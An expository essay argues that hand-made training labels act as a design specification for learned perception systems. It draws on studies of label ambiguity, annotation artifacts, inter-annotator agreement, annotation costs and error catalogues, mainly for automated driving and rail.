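# Training data as a design specification: the quality and cost of hand-made labels

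## What it means to treat training data as a design specification

Supervised learning builds software from examples instead of written rules. Developers collect inputs, such as street photographs, and annotators label each one with the answer the software should give. Annotators usually work from an annotation guideline, a document that sets out what to label and how to decide hard cases. A training algorithm then adjusts the model's parameters (millions or more in a modern neural network) to bring its outputs as close to the labels as the algorithm can.

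In conventional engineering, engineers write a requirements specification (what the system must do, and under which conditions) and a design specification (how to build it so that it meets those requirements), then check the finished product against both. A trained model has no design specification, because nobody chose its parameters. Several groups of engineers, many of them working on cars, trains and aircraft, have proposed that the labelled data serve much of the purpose of a design specification. On that view, a careless label is a design fault, and cutting the labelling budget means spending less on design.

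### A person pushing a bicycle

Suppose a company wants a pedestrian detector for a car, and asks annotators to label the pedestrians in a set of photographs. One photograph shows a man pushing his bicycle along the kerb. The requirement to find pedestrians doesn't settle whether he counts as one. The guideline's author has to decide or, if the author never thought of the case, the annotator does.

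Suppose the annotators choose "pedestrian", and 500 photographs of people walking bicycles enter the training set with that label. During training, the algorithm compares the model's output on each photograph with the label and adjusts the parameters to reduce the difference. An output of "cyclist" counts as an error, so training makes that output less likely. If the annotators had chosen "cyclist", the same code and photographs would have produced a detector that reports a cyclist. If the car's planning software predicts that cyclists will keep moving along the road and pedestrians will step off the kerb, the annotators' choice affects how the car brakes, even though it isn't recorded anywhere in the code.

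Real datasets differ on such cases. *The Cityscapes Dataset for Semantic Urban Scene Understanding* (Cordts, Omran and colleagues, 2016) defines a "person" as someone who relies mainly on their legs to move, and includes people pushing bicycles. Its "rider" class covers people who rely on a device, including users of Segways and wheelchairs. Under the guidelines of the robotaxi company Waymo, reproduced in *Guideline-Consistent Segmentation via Multi-Agent Refinement* (2025), a person on a Segway is a pedestrian. In *MicroVision* (2026), a set of street scenes filmed from an e-scooter and a bicycle, the man at the kerb would get two labels, one for him and one for the bicycle. Detectors trained on the Cityscapes and Waymo labels should therefore classify a woman on a Segway differently, and each would be correct by its own labels.

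Better guidelines help only up to a point. *Ambiguous Annotations* (Schwirten, Scholz and colleagues, 2024) describes a common rule that a cyclist waiting at a red light counts as a pedestrian if at least one foot is on the ground. Annotators can't apply this rule to a photograph in which a parked car hides the feet. The team can add a rule for hidden feet, but no finite list covers every case, and a long guideline causes its own mistakes because annotators can't remember all of it.

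The same group tested whether doubtful labels change a trained detector. They scored each object in a pedestrian dataset, EuroCity Persons, for ambiguity on the question "is this a human being?", which annotators could answer with yes, no or can't tell. The score runs from 0 to 1 and rises as the yes and no answers even out and as more people can't tell. Six yes, two no and two can't tell give a score of 0.6. They then trained one detector on everything and another without the objects that scored 0.65 or more. Removing those objects changed the detector's behaviour without any change to the code. The second detector raised fewer false alarms but missed slightly more people, and it did better on the benchmark's combined measure except where other objects hid much of the person. Ambiguous objects are often hidden ones, so the pruning had also removed much of what the detector needed for those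 scenes. The scores came from a model's estimate of how annotators would answer, not from new annotations, and the question differed from the bicycle question.

### The proposal of 2019

Kuwajima, Yasuoka and Nakae, who all worked at DENSO, a Japanese maker of car parts, put the idea in engineering terms in *Engineering problems in machine learning systems* (2019). They asked how to fit a trained model into a development process that runs from requirement to design to verification. They argued that such a model lacks a design specification and that more discipline won't fix this, because high-performing models learn their parameters from data too complex for engineers to specify by hand. If engineers could write down the rule that separates pedestrians from lamp posts, pixel by pixel, they wouldn't need to train a model.

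Because of this lack, retraining after a small change can alter the whole model, so engineers can't confine a modification to one part or predict how long it will take. They also can't tell in advance whether two models installed as backups for each other share the same weaknesses.

Their remedy relies on the data: "Engineers cannot design the training; however, they can design the training data." Training data thus become "a large indirect part of the design specification". They are indirect because a labelled dataset specifies answers and leaves the algorithm to find a mechanism that produces them, whereas a bridge drawing specifies the girders themselves. The rest of the specification is a record of the model's structure and the training settings, including the random seeds, which fix the chance elements of a training run.

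Test data, by contrast, serve as the requirements specification. Developers usually collect one dataset and split it into training and test data, so a good test score shows only that the model handles more data of the same kind. Kuwajima and colleagues propose that the developer and the client agree on the test data first. Their example assigns 40% of the test data to fine days, 30% to fine nights, 20% to rainy days and 10% to rainy nights, and sets separate targets for each condition. The model should recognise 90% of pedestrians and 80% of vehicles on a fine day, and 85% of each on a fine night. Engineers build the training data only after the test data are agreed, then find where the model is weak and collect more examples of that kind.

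This is a hypothesis about an ideal process. The three engineers did not try it on a product, and they knew of no accepted method for designing training data. They also checked 366 elements of an international software-quality standard, SQuARE, against four shortcomings of trained models. Of the 1,464 combinations, 20 caused problems. The lack of a design specification accounted for only two of these, far fewer than the lack of a requirements specification or the lack of robustness. That count may slightly understate the harm from bad labels, because the standard's data-quality section covers data stored inside a product, such as a customer address list, and omits training data.

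The paper says little about labels. It counts the quality of "manually annotated supervisory signals" (the hand-made labels that mark the right outputs for the algorithm) as part of training data quality, and adds that this quality trades off against the cost of labour. It neither measures label quality nor gives a price, so it doesn't show how steep the trade-off is.

### Requirement, partial specification or source code

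*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) treats the training data and learning parameters as the source of most, perhaps all, of a learned component's low-level functional requirements. There is a case for this, since nothing else in the project specifies that a man pushing a bicycle should be classified as a "pedestrian". But a model that reproduces its training labels perfectly would then meet those requirements, whatever the labels were. If annotators had labelled every wheelchair user as a vehicle, there would be no low-level requirement to show that the labels were wrong.

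On a more modest reading, the data is one part of a specification and written rules are another. Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki (2017), in *An Analysis of ISO 26262*, argue that rules can only partly specify a category such as "pedestrian" and that examples are also needed. The *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) discusses a written description that turns out to exclude people in wheelchairs. Examples can fill such gaps, and sometimes they are the only way to specify a function. The white paper concludes that the dataset is part of the system specification and must meet the same requirements for correctness, completeness and consistency as any written item.

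A third comparison, from programming, appears in *Requirements Engineering for Machine Learning* (Vogelsang and Borg, 2019), which quotes an analogy from Breck and colleagues at Google. In it, training is like compilation, code and training data together are the source, and the trained model is the binary. The analogy supports the good practices of testing the data, keeping old versions and being ready to roll back. But nobody can tell what one label among a hundred thousand does, as a programmer roughly can with a line of code. After interviewing four data scientists, Vogelsang and Borg expected "data requirements" to become a new class of requirement. One of the four, with more than twenty years in the field, doubted that writing requirements for data would help, because the data are what they are.

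That doubt applies more strongly to records a company already holds than to labels it is about to commission. For new labels, the guidebook from Google PAIR, a research group on people and AI, recommends writing a dataset specification before collection starts, much as a product team writes its product requirements first. People can then review the guideline and the specification, but the training algorithm receives only the labels, so the model follows the labels wherever they differ from those documents. The design reading seems the most useful for questions of label quality, because it allows a label to be checked against a requirement and found wrong.

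### Many models, one set of labels

The main objection to all these readings is that labels don't fully determine the model. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training process underspecified when it can return many models that score equally well on held-out data, meaning test examples from the same source as the training data. They trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image-recognition network, on the labelled photographs of ImageNet, changing only the random seed. On the usual test images the copies scored almost the same, averaging 75.9% accuracy with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. On coarsely pixelated versions of those images the average fell to 19.7%, and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. A copy's score on the usual images was a poor predictor of its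 score on the pixelated ones.

The team also trained ten copies of a model that looks for diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina, again varying only the random starting point. The copies' scores varied more on images from a camera type absent from training than on the standard test. Two copies whose confidence matched the facts equally well on four familiar camera types diverged markedly on the fifth. Every copy had the same labels, so if the labels are the design, ten products built to one design behaved differently on a new camera type, and which one a hospital got would depend on chance.

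Written specifications leave things open too. Two contractors can build from the same drawing and choose different screws, but they must still follow the drawing on everything it covers. Similarly, D'Amour and colleagues borrow the term "contract" to describe success on held-out data, which guarantees average performance on future data from the same source. All 50 networks met that guarantee. Kuwajima and colleagues never claimed that data were the whole design, and their list of things to record includes the seed.

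The reply holds, but its guarantee covers only averages. Any two of the 50 networks disagreed on about 16% of the ordinary test images, so even on those images the labels fixed the overall score more tightly than the answer for a given image. Also, an engineer can usually list what a drawing leaves open, but nobody has such a list for a labelled dataset. D'Amour and colleagues recommend stress tests for each behaviour the application needs. *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018) suggests building known rules into training as constraints, but describes research on this as in its infancy.

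### Validity, completeness and innocuity

Labels can also specify too much. Picard, Chapdelaine and colleagues (2020) wrote *Ensuring Dataset Quality for Machine Learning Certification* for people who certify trains and aircraft. Their example is a camera system that recognises the state of railway light signals. They judge a dataset by the same criteria that engineers apply to any requirement.

Training data is valid if every pair of input and label complies with the higher-level specification, and the team must check each pair before training on it. For example, a red signal labelled green is invalid.

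Completeness means that the data represent all the conditions the system can be expected to meet in use. A requirement to work "day and night", for example, might become a range of light levels. But high-level documents omit most of the conditions that matter, and experience reveals only some of them. Train drivers know that speed makes a signal harder to read, but they have no reason to notice the effect of temperature, which may matter to a learned model. Picard and colleagues propose tracing the light's whole path from signal to sensor and listing whatever could alter the image on the way, such as rain, camera vibration or the banking of the track.

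Innocuity means that the dataset specifies only the intended function, or that the team shows any extra function to be harmless to safety. This is the hardest demand to check, because the fault need not lie in any single example. If every pushed bicycle in a correctly labelled training set happens to be on a zebra crossing, the labels also fit the unintended rule "a figure with a bicycle is a pedestrian if there are white stripes on the road".

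The Stanford Natural Language Inference dataset (SNLI) contains pairs of sentences, each made up of a premise and a hypothesis. Given the premise, a model must say whether the hypothesis is definitely true (entailment), might be true (neutral) or is definitely false (contradiction). Crowd workers were each given an image caption as the premise and wrote one hypothesis for each of the three labels. Because the task is about how the two sentences relate, the hypothesis alone should reveal very little about the label.

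Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, trained a simple text classifier on the hypotheses without the premises. It picked the right label 67.0% of the time, compared with 34.3% for always choosing the most common label. On MultiNLI, a later dataset with more varied texts, the classifier was right about 53% of the time.

The clues came from the workers' habits. They often contradicted a caption by adding "no" or "nobody", or by saying that someone was sleeping. They wrote neutral sentences by adding a motive or a purpose, which also made the sentences longer, and entailed ones by replacing a specific word with a general one or deleting words. The workers probably picked up some of these habits from the guideline. Its sample premise was about two dogs running through a field, and its sample entailment mentioned animals outdoors.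 "Outdoors" and "animal" were among the words most typical of entailment across the dataset.

To test whether models that see both sentences rely on the same clues, Gururangan and colleagues split the test set into examples their hypothesis-only classifier got right and examples it got wrong. Three strong models of the time scored between 92% and 94% on the first group and between 69% and 73% on the second. The second group may be inherently harder, which would explain some of the gap, but a difference of more than twenty points is consistent with heavy reliance on the clues. The artifacts make no individual example incorrect, as Gururangan and colleagues stress, so SNLI could pass a label-by-label check of validity and still fail on innocuity.

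Removing these clues from a finished dataset is difficult. If a team deletes the contradictions that contain "no", the word survives mostly in neutral and entailed sentences and becomes a clue for those labels. They suggest balancing such features across the labels instead, or flagging overused tricks while the workers are still writing. *Adversarial NLI* (2019) describes data that people wrote specifically to fool existing models, and hypothesis-only models did poorly on it. In its second and third rounds, however, the full model did barely better than the one without premises, which the paper attributes to the difficulty of the test. Having a language model write the sentences doesn't remove the problem either. In *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024), GPT-4's sentences contained clues similar to those in the crowd workers' sentences,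 but stronger. A hypothesis-only classifier trained on SNLI scored 72% on SNLI's own evaluation set and 88% on the sentences GPT-4 wrote.

### Measuring the quality of labels

Annotation teams measure validity more often than Picard's other demands. The direct measure of validity is accuracy, the share of labels that match a reference standard. A reference standard is a set of labels that everyone agrees to treat as correct when judging other labels or a model, often because experts made them. People still make these labels, so they can be wrong.

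A single accuracy figure doesn't show whether labeling errors are random or systematic, and that difference matters most for design. Random errors are scattered and make the specification less clear, while systematic errors recur on the same kind of example and change one of its rules. Suppose a dataset has 100,000 street images, of which 1,000 show someone pushing a bicycle, and the guideline calls these people pedestrians. If annotators mislabel 1% of all images at random, about ten of the pushed bicycles will have a wrong label and 990 a right one, and the detector will most likely learn the intended rule. If annotators instead misread the guideline and mark all 1,000 as cyclists, but label every other image correctly, accuracy is still 99%, but the detector will learn to reliably call these people cyclists.

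Often no reference standard exists, so teams compare annotators with each other. For example, two annotators might each answer "is there a pedestrian?" for the same 100 images.

| | Annotator B: yes | Annotator B: no | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annotator A: yes | 30 | 10 | 40 |
| Annotator A: no | 5 | 55 | 60 |
| Total | 35 | 65 | 100 |

They agree on 85 images, so observed agreement is 0.85. Some of that would happen by luck. If each annotator kept the same share of yes answers but handed them out blindly, both would say yes on 0.40 × 0.35 = 0.14 of the images and both would say no on 0.60 × 0.65 = 0.39, which makes a chance agreement of 0.53. Cohen's kappa, which Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, expresses how much of the possible improvement over chance the annotators achieved:

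kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.85 − 0.53) / (1 − 0.53) ≈ 0.68

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The correction for chance matters most when one answer is rare. If each annotator says yes to only 5 of the 100 images, and 2 of these are the same, they agree on 94 images. But chance agreement is 0.905, so kappa is only about 0.37.

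High agreement, even after the correction, shows that annotators are consistent, but not that they are correct. In the example of the misread guideline, the annotators would agree almost perfectly on the pushed bicycles, and their kappa would rise the more consistently they applied the shared misreading. A guideline can also be clear and faithfully applied but wrong for the product. Annotators who follow the Cityscapes definitions should agree that a wheelchair user is a rider, but that label is wrong for a company whose car must treat that person as a pedestrian. SNLI was designed to collect labels with high agreement, and it still contained the artifacts.

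Low agreement is just as easy to misread. Schwirten and colleagues point out that people who talk of "label noise" usually assume there is a true label that the annotator failed to give. But there may be no way to tell from an image what a distant blur at dusk is. Two careful experts will then label it differently, and replacing them would not help.

### What the labels cost

The price of a labelled dataset has a part that grows with its size and a part that mostly doesn't:

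total cost = n × (e + k × c) + guideline writing + annotator training + review + rework

Here n is the number of examples, e the cost of obtaining one example, k the number of labels per example and c the cost of one label. At invented prices of €0.50 per image and €0.10 per label, 10,000 images with one label each make the first term €6,000. A team on a fixed budget has to choose between more examples and more labels for each. Extra independent labels help against random errors, which tend to cancel out. They don't correct a misreading that all the annotators share, so in that case the money has to go into the guideline, the training or the review.

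Budgets tend to leave out the cost of rework. Suppose the team has labelled all 10,000 images when it learns that its guideline never mentioned pushed bicycles and that annotators labelled them inconsistently. An extra paragraph in the guideline would have taken a few minutes to write. Perhaps 200 images are affected, and relabelling them costs €20. But nobody noted which images they were, so somebody has to look through the entire set at €0.03 an image, which costs another €300. The engineers must then retrain and retest the model.

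A fault in the data costs more if it surfaces only in use. Google PAIR calls such delayed effects data cascades, and illustrates them with a hypothetical app that tells users which plants are safe to touch or eat. Its makers train it mostly on North American plants because they already have a labelled set, and hear about its mistakes from users in South America after release. *Early-Stage Quality Assurance in Annotation Pipelines Is More Cost-Effective Than Late-Stage Validation* (2026) makes the general claim in its title. Researchers are still studying how to balance cost and quality, as in *Minority Reports* (2025).

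Dataset designers can also decide openly to save labour. For Cityscapes, Cordts and colleagues had annotators trace the outline of every object in a street scene. Tracing around holes would have taken too long, so they ruled that whatever shows through a hole belongs to the surrounding object. Car windows count as holes, so the pixels that show a driver behind the windscreen of a closed car are labelled "car" rather than "person".

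## Labels for automated driving and rail

A car that brakes for pedestrians depends on labels that pass through several companies. Carmakers usually buy much of their perception software, which interprets camera and sensor data, from suppliers. These suppliers increasingly send their images to specialist annotation firms. At each step someone restates the requirement in more detail, and the detector learns from the version the annotators apply.

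### From the carmaker to the detector

Heyn, Habibullah and colleagues (2023), in *Automotive Perception Software Development*, interviewed 19 people about this chain, from three carmakers, one supplier and one annotation company. An engineer who builds vision systems said that customers send him very abstract requirements, such as never missing a pedestrian. No annotator can apply that to a photograph, so he breaks it down until each component has a requirement it can meet.

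The carmaker's requirement covers a woman who is standing behind a parked car and visible only from the waist up, but it doesn't specify how to label her. In most driving datasets the label is a box, a rectangle around the object with a class name attached. The supplier has to decide whether her box should enclose only the visible half of her body or all of it, including her hidden legs. The guideline's author turns that decision into a rule. An annotator, who may have 20 seconds for the whole image, draws the box. A reviewer then checks a sample of the finished images and sends back any with faults.

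If annotators regularly end the box around a partly hidden pedestrian at the parked car's bonnet, the detector learns to end its boxes there too. If an annotator misses the pedestrian altogether, the training algorithm treats that part of the image as background and penalises the detector for finding them.

The interviewees worried more about inconsistent labels than about imprecise drawing. One had seen hundreds of annotators interpret the same specification differently, so that the same type of object was given different classes in different images. He thought this was a bigger problem than a border two pixels out of place, and another participant in the same group interview said it was also much harder to fix. When Heyn and colleagues presented their findings at a workshop of 25 practitioners, consistency received the most votes of any annotation problem and pixel precision received none.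 The lead was small, though, at about five votes out of 31.

All the interviewees agreed that annotation costs rise linearly with the number of labels but exponentially with their quality. If so, the trade-off that Kuwajima and colleagues mentioned would be steep. But this is the interviewees' impression from experience, and the study contains no prices to support it.

Buying labels also takes more discussion with the supplier than buying brake discs. An employee of one carmaker said that his company had chosen suppliers it could talk to, so that the two sides could change a specification without reopening the contract. He said that the purchasing manager's dream of sending a drawing to five vendors and picking the cheapest doesn't work for learned components.

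### Minutes per image

The price of a label depends heavily on its type. To draw a box in a photograph, an annotator only has to mark two opposite corners. A 3D box needs a position, length, width, height and heading, and annotators usually fit it to the cloud of distance measurements from a lidar (a laser scanner). For a pixel mask, the annotator traces the outline of everything in the scene.

The best-known annotation times for masks come from Cityscapes. Cordts and colleagues report that annotation and quality control took more than an hour and a half per image for the 5,000 finely labelled images. For another 20,000 images, annotators made coarse labels by drawing rough polygons over as much of each image as they could in under seven minutes. The only rule was that each polygon contain a single class. At those rates, the fine labels took at least 7,500 hours and the coarse ones at most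 about 2,300.

Cordts and colleagues had the finely labelled images labelled coarsely as well, and 97% of the pixels with a coarse label had the same class in the fine version. Two annotators who finely labelled the same 30 images agreed on 96% of pixels, so by this measure the cheaper coarse labels were about as reliable as a second careful annotator's.

The coarse labels cover only 67.5% of pixels, compared with 97.1% for the fine ones, and much of what is missing lies along the edges of objects. *Semantic Segmentation with Scarce Data* (2018) reports an intersection over union of only 47.81% between the two versions, averaged over the classes. This measure is the area that two masks share divided by the area that either one covers. The cheaper coarse labels give a model little information about where a pedestrian ends and the road begins, though a buyer who saw only the 97% agreement figure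 would think them nearly as good as the fine ones.

*Urban Scene Semantic Segmentation with Low-Cost Coarse Annotation* (2022) reports similar times for BDD100K, another driving dataset. A fine mask took about 75 minutes and a coarse one took seven. The researchers timed themselves on only ten images for each kind of mask. They also drew the masks by hand, so a team that corrects a model's proposals should need less time.

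Boxes take much less work than masks. The average finely labelled Cityscapes image contains about seven people and twelve vehicles. At an assumed 20 seconds per 2D box and one minute per 3D box, drawing boxes around all of them would take about six minutes in 2D and 19 minutes in 3D, compared with 90 minutes for the mask.

### Eighteen kinds of annotation error

Saeeda, Mohamad and colleagues (2025), in *Data Annotation Quality Problems in AI-Enabled Perception System Development*, catalogued problems along the annotation chain. They held 19 interviews with 20 experts from six companies and four research institutes in Europe and the UK, recording more than 50 hours. They derived 64 candidate problems from about 1,050 passages, dropped those with three mentions or fewer, and kept 18 "error types" under three headings.

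| Completeness | Accuracy | Consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Missing attributes | Wrong class | Disagreement between annotators |
| No feedback loop | Bounding-box errors | Ambiguous instructions |
| Privacy and compliance gaps | Wrong level of detail | Annotators unaware of the purpose |
| Missing edge cases | Insufficient guidance | Misaligned hand-offs |
| Selection bias | Bias-driven errors | Limited review and logging |
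| Unsynchronised sensors | | No common frameworks or standards |
| | | Misalignment between sensors |

A dataset is complete if it contains everything it should, including rare scenes and attributes such as "partly hidden". It is accurate if its labels match the scenes, and consistent if different annotators or tools would label the same thing in the same way.

The wrong level of detail, which the group calls a granularity mismatch, can make a correct label impossible. One interviewee's project used a list of classes from the United States that had no entry for trams. An annotator using such a list can label a tram as a bus or a train, or leave it out. None of these is right, however careful the annotator is, and if annotators choose differently, the detector gets contradictory examples.

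How much a bounding-box error matters depends on what the box is for. One interviewee said that some clients insist on a margin of ten pixels. That is 5% of the height of a pedestrian who is 200 pixels tall in the image, but 25% for one who is farther away and 40 pixels tall, so the same tolerance is looser for distant pedestrians. Another interviewee warned that boxes that are too small cause trouble in collision avoidance. A tolerance that treats oversized and undersized boxes alike ignores the fact that an oversized box may make the car brake early, whereas an undersized one may lead it to steer through space that someone occupies.

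Errors caused by bias are systematic. One interviewee recalled subsets of the data in which a whole group, such as red cars, had wrong labels. Another said that annotators had "rubber-stamped" the labels an automatic tool proposed. If the tool labels every delivery van as a car and annotators accept those labels, the detector will learn to make the same mistake.

Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2026), in *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete*, measured a similar effect by asking annotators to classify objects with and without a suggested class. The suggestion raised the share of answers for that class by about six percentage points on Cityscapes and by about 17 on kitchen objects in COCO, a collection of everyday photographs. They found no such effect on KITTI's street scenes, recorded in Germany. How much annotators defer to a suggestion seems to depend on how hard the objects are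 to tell apart.

Many of the 18 entries, such as a missing feedback loop, describe causes of bad labels rather than errors visible in an image. Saeeda and colleagues include such entries deliberately, to cover the whole life cycle of the data, but the categories overlap as a result. One vague rule about hidden pedestrians could count as both insufficient guidance and ambiguous instructions, and the results could count as both disagreement and box errors. The cut-off also favours common complaints over rare ones, regardless of how dangerous the problems are.

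Four practitioners reviewed the list, and a carmaker's safety expert compared it to the failure-mode catalogues that engineers already use to trace faults. This feedback is good evidence that the list is useful in meetings, but not of how much damage each error does, because the study records what experts believe and does not compare detectors trained with and without a given error. Saeeda and colleagues call for studies that measure the damage.

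### What a tight budget does

Saeeda, Mohamad and colleagues (2025) used the same interviews for a second paper, *RE for AI in Practice* (RE is requirements engineering), on the requirements given to annotators. They report that money affects labels at several points. A quality expert at an annotation firm described a cut in manual checks from 10% of the work to 5%. According to the paper, this led to misclassifications in the unchecked data.

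Suppose a dataset has 100,000 labels, of which 2,000 are wrong. A reviewer who checks a random 10% will see about 200 of the wrong ones, and one who checks 5% will see about 100. Correcting those would still leave about 1,800 or 1,900 errors. Sampling at these rates corrects few errors directly, and its main value is in revealing patterns that the team can then look for in the rest of the dataset. Halving the sample makes those patterns harder to spot. If annotators have misread a rule that affects only 40 labels, a 10% check will find four of the errors on average and a 5% check will find two, and a reviewer could easily mistake two errors for unrelated slips.

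Tight budgets also affect staffing. A data scientist at a supplier of safety software said that annotation is low-paid work and can't attract domain experts. Firms hire generalists, train them for each project, and lose that investment when the annotators leave. Some annotators skip edge cases to meet their quotas. Budget pressure therefore reduces effort on the cases that interviewees most often described as hard to specify, where the guidelines are already weakest.

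The paper's only figure for the cost of repair comes from the same data scientist, who said that fixing errors caused by a tight budget cost three times as much as proper labelling would have cost at the start. No financial accounts support this estimate, and it is unclear whether it refers to each faulty label or to the whole job.

Suppose careful labelling costs €1 per object and needs no repair, hurried labelling costs €0.60, and each repair costs €3. Hurrying saves €0.40 per object, so it pays if fewer than about 13% of the labels need repair. If the threefold cost applies to the whole job rather than to each repair, hurrying never pays. The 13% figure assumes that the team finds every wrong label, which is unlikely when it has just cut its reviews. A research engineer in the same study said that his team had saved days on annotation but spent months debugging as a result.

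### What label errors do to a detector

Measuring the damage from wrong labels requires an experiment in which only the labels change. *Building Blocks for Robust and Effective Semi-Supervised Real-World Object Detection* (2025) describes one on the KITTI driving dataset. The detector learned from human labels on a tenth of the images and from a model's predictions on others. With the original labels it scored 47.16 on mean average precision, a scale from 0 to 100 that rewards finding objects and penalises false alarms. Giving a random 20% of the labelled objects a wrong class lowered the score to 35.91, a loss of almost a quarter. A correction step brought label accuracy back to within about four percentage points of its original level and raised the score to 42.55.

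The loss is large, but the setting may exaggerate it. With so few human labels, a detector that learns a wrong class can pass the error on through its guesses. Randomly swapped class labels are also an unusual error. The researchers note that an annotator is less likely to mistake a car for a pedestrian than to place a box imprecisely, although noise in the boxes seemed to do comparable damage.

Other experiments introduce errors into the boxes themselves. *Impact of Localization Errors on Label Quality for Online HD Map Construction* (2026) cites Adhikari and colleagues, who removed a percentage of the boxes before training, and two other groups that also shifted classes or distorted boxes. The paper extends the idea to road-map labels, which end up in the wrong place if the recording car's estimated position or heading is wrong. Researchers who inject errors know exactly which labels they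 changed, but human annotators don't miss objects at random.

Penquitt and colleagues relabelled four well-known datasets, including KITTI and Cityscapes, to find out what the original labels had missed. Several annotators in turn marked every object they could see, others drew the boxes, and at least eleven people judged the class of each object. Experts then checked a sample of images against both sets of labels. The original Cityscapes labels had missed 11.1% of the visible objects, and the new ones missed 3.8%. For KITTI, the original labels had missed 41.5% and the new ones 11.6%.

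The KITTI figure overstates the problem, because Penquitt and colleagues counted as missing the objects that annotators had deliberately left unlabelled in regions marked "don't care". Many of the other missing objects were tiny. The group found 22,710 missing boxes in KITTI, but only 961 when they counted only objects at least 40 pixels tall with a high-confidence label. By that stricter count, misplaced boxes were more common than missing ones in every dataset except Cityscapes. The paper's claim that missing boxes are the main problem thus holds mostly for small or doubtful objects, though a small object in a driving scene may be a child who is still far away.

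The group also scored existing detectors against both sets of labels. The score for YOLOv8-L, a standard detector trained on the original KITTI labels, fell from 74.7 on those labels to 26.7 on the new ones. The score for Grounding DINO, which finds objects from a text description and was not specifically trained on KITTI, rose from 29.2 to 39.4, overtaking YOLOv8-L. On Cityscapes, where the old labels were more complete, both models' scores rose.

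None of the detectors in this comparison were trained on the new labels, so the scores don't show how much that training would improve them. In preliminary experiments, training on the annotators' divided votes only slightly improved how well a detector's confidence matched human judgement. The scores do suggest that the detectors trained on KITTI had learned its convention about which objects to leave out, which helped their scores only when the test labels followed the same convention. KITTI would be the wrong specification for a carmaker that needs to detect those objects, even if every box were perfectly drawn.

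Motion causes errors in 3D box labels. A lidar typically takes about a tenth of a second to scan its surroundings, and a car at 20 metres per second moves two metres in that time, so the measurements don't all correspond to one position of the car. *Correcting and Quantifying Systematic Errors in 3D Box Annotations for Autonomous Driving* (2026) estimates the resulting errors in three datasets. The researchers then shifted the boxes in the validation labels of one dataset, Argoverse 2, by errors of the size they had found, and scored a published detector again. Its scores dropped by more than the margin that had once put it first on that benchmark. Only the test labels changed, not the detector, so the result casts doubt on the ranking of detectors but doesn't show how the errors affect training.

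Finding wrong labels in a finished dataset is slow. One approach is to run a detector over the images and check every object it reports that has no matching label. On Cityscapes, Penquitt and colleagues found that only 1.5% of these reports were real label errors. Checking only the reports in which the detector was most confident raised this to 28%, but found just 44% of the errors. Three methods designed to find label errors did worse, although they had done well in earlier tests with artificial errors.

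### Writing the requirement down

Many annotation faults begin before anyone draws a box, so it makes sense to fix the specification first. Peng, Saeeda and colleagues (2025) propose two documents for this in *A Data Annotation Requirements Representation and Specification (DARS)*. The first, the negotiation card, records what the buyer and the annotation firm agreed for a dataset. Its six fields cover the purpose of the system, the conditions and people the images must include, legal limits, tools and classes, quality checks, and who may change the guideline.

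The worked example is an emergency braking system for city streets. The card defines anyone on foot as a pedestrian, including people who push a bicycle or scooter. People in wheelchairs count as riders but get an extra "wheelchair" attribute. They move more slowly than other riders, and the software that predicts their path must account for this. At least 10% of the road users in the images must be wheelchair users and 15% e-scooter users. The buyer audits 10% of each week's work and can reject a batch if the annotators missed 1% or more of the road users.

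That last threshold is ambitious. The original Cityscapes annotators missed about one object in nine, and even the relabelling by Penquitt and colleagues missed nearly one in 25. The comparison is rough because those counts include small and distant objects of every class. But unless the card specifies how small or hidden a road user must be for a miss not to count, the two companies may well argue over every rejected batch. It helps that the card classes a missed road user within 50 metres as a safety failure, but the 99% target isn't limited to that range.

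The second document is a template for single rules. Each rule names a trigger, a context, an action and, if needed, a constraint. For the woman behind the parked car, the example from Peng and colleagues comes to this:

> When a pedestrian in an urban environment is partly hidden, the annotator shall draw the box around the pedestrian's full estimated body, including the estimated position of the feet on the ground.

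The template also has a field for the reason behind the rule. In this case, the path-prediction software needs the whole body and the point where it touches the ground. The field addresses a complaint from annotators, who said in the interviews that they could do better work if they knew what the labels were for. Other fields link the rule to an entry on the card, show a picture and state how a reviewer will test compliance.

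The test is the difficult part. The template's sample criterion is an intersection over union of at least 0.95 with the reference box. If the reference box is 100 pixels tall and the annotator's box differs only in ending six pixels lower, the overlap is 100/106, or about 0.94, and the label fails. But the feet are behind a car, so the lower edge of the reference box is also a guess. For hidden objects, a looser limit or a range of acceptable positions would be fairer.

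Peng and colleagues evaluated DARS on paper by checking which of the 44 root causes behind the 18 error types its documents address. The card addresses 29 causes and the template 18, and together they cover at least one cause of every error type. Saeeda and another author had also worked on the error list, and the group acknowledges that its mapping may be biased. No annotation team had used DARS on a live project, so there is no evidence yet on whether it improves labels or what the extra paperwork costs. Peng and colleagues also acknowledge that a better document won't prevent annotator fatigue or stop people from trusting an automatic tool too much.

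Standards set a more general framework. ISO/PAS 8800, a 2024 specification on the safety of AI in road vehicles, treats a dataset, including its labels, as having its own life cycle, from requirements and design to verification and maintenance. ISO/IEC 5259, a series on data quality for machine learning, includes guidance on organising the labelling of training data. Saeeda and colleagues describe it as requiring clear and consistent data, and found that companies use it alongside their own rules. But a quality expert at an annotation firm told them that providers are difficult to compare because no universal benchmark exists. A general standard also can't settle whether a wheelchair user should be labelled as a rider, since the answer depends on the car.

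### Checking the sun over the railway

DARS is mainly about what a label means. The rail-signal project of Picard and colleagues puts as much effort into choosing which images to label as into defining the labels. Their camera system would take over a task that train drivers now do, and the safety of the whole line depends on that task.

The proposal consists of three documents. The definition standard contains about 50 general recommendations for any learned system. One, for example, is that classes should appear in the data in the same proportions as in operation unless the team can justify a difference. The requirement specification applies these recommendations to a specific project and adds any that follow from the system's own requirements. The verification plan gives a procedure for checking each requirement, either as a program or as instructions for a human inspector.

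The sun's elevation is their example of an automatic check. A low sun casts long shadows and can cause glare in the lens, so the specification sets out what share of the images should fall into each range of elevation. The program works as follows:

1. It reads the time and the GPS position recorded with each image.
2. From these it calculates how high the sun stood at that moment.
3. It counts the images in each range of elevation.
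4. It compares the counts with the specification and rejects the dataset if any range is off by more than 10%.

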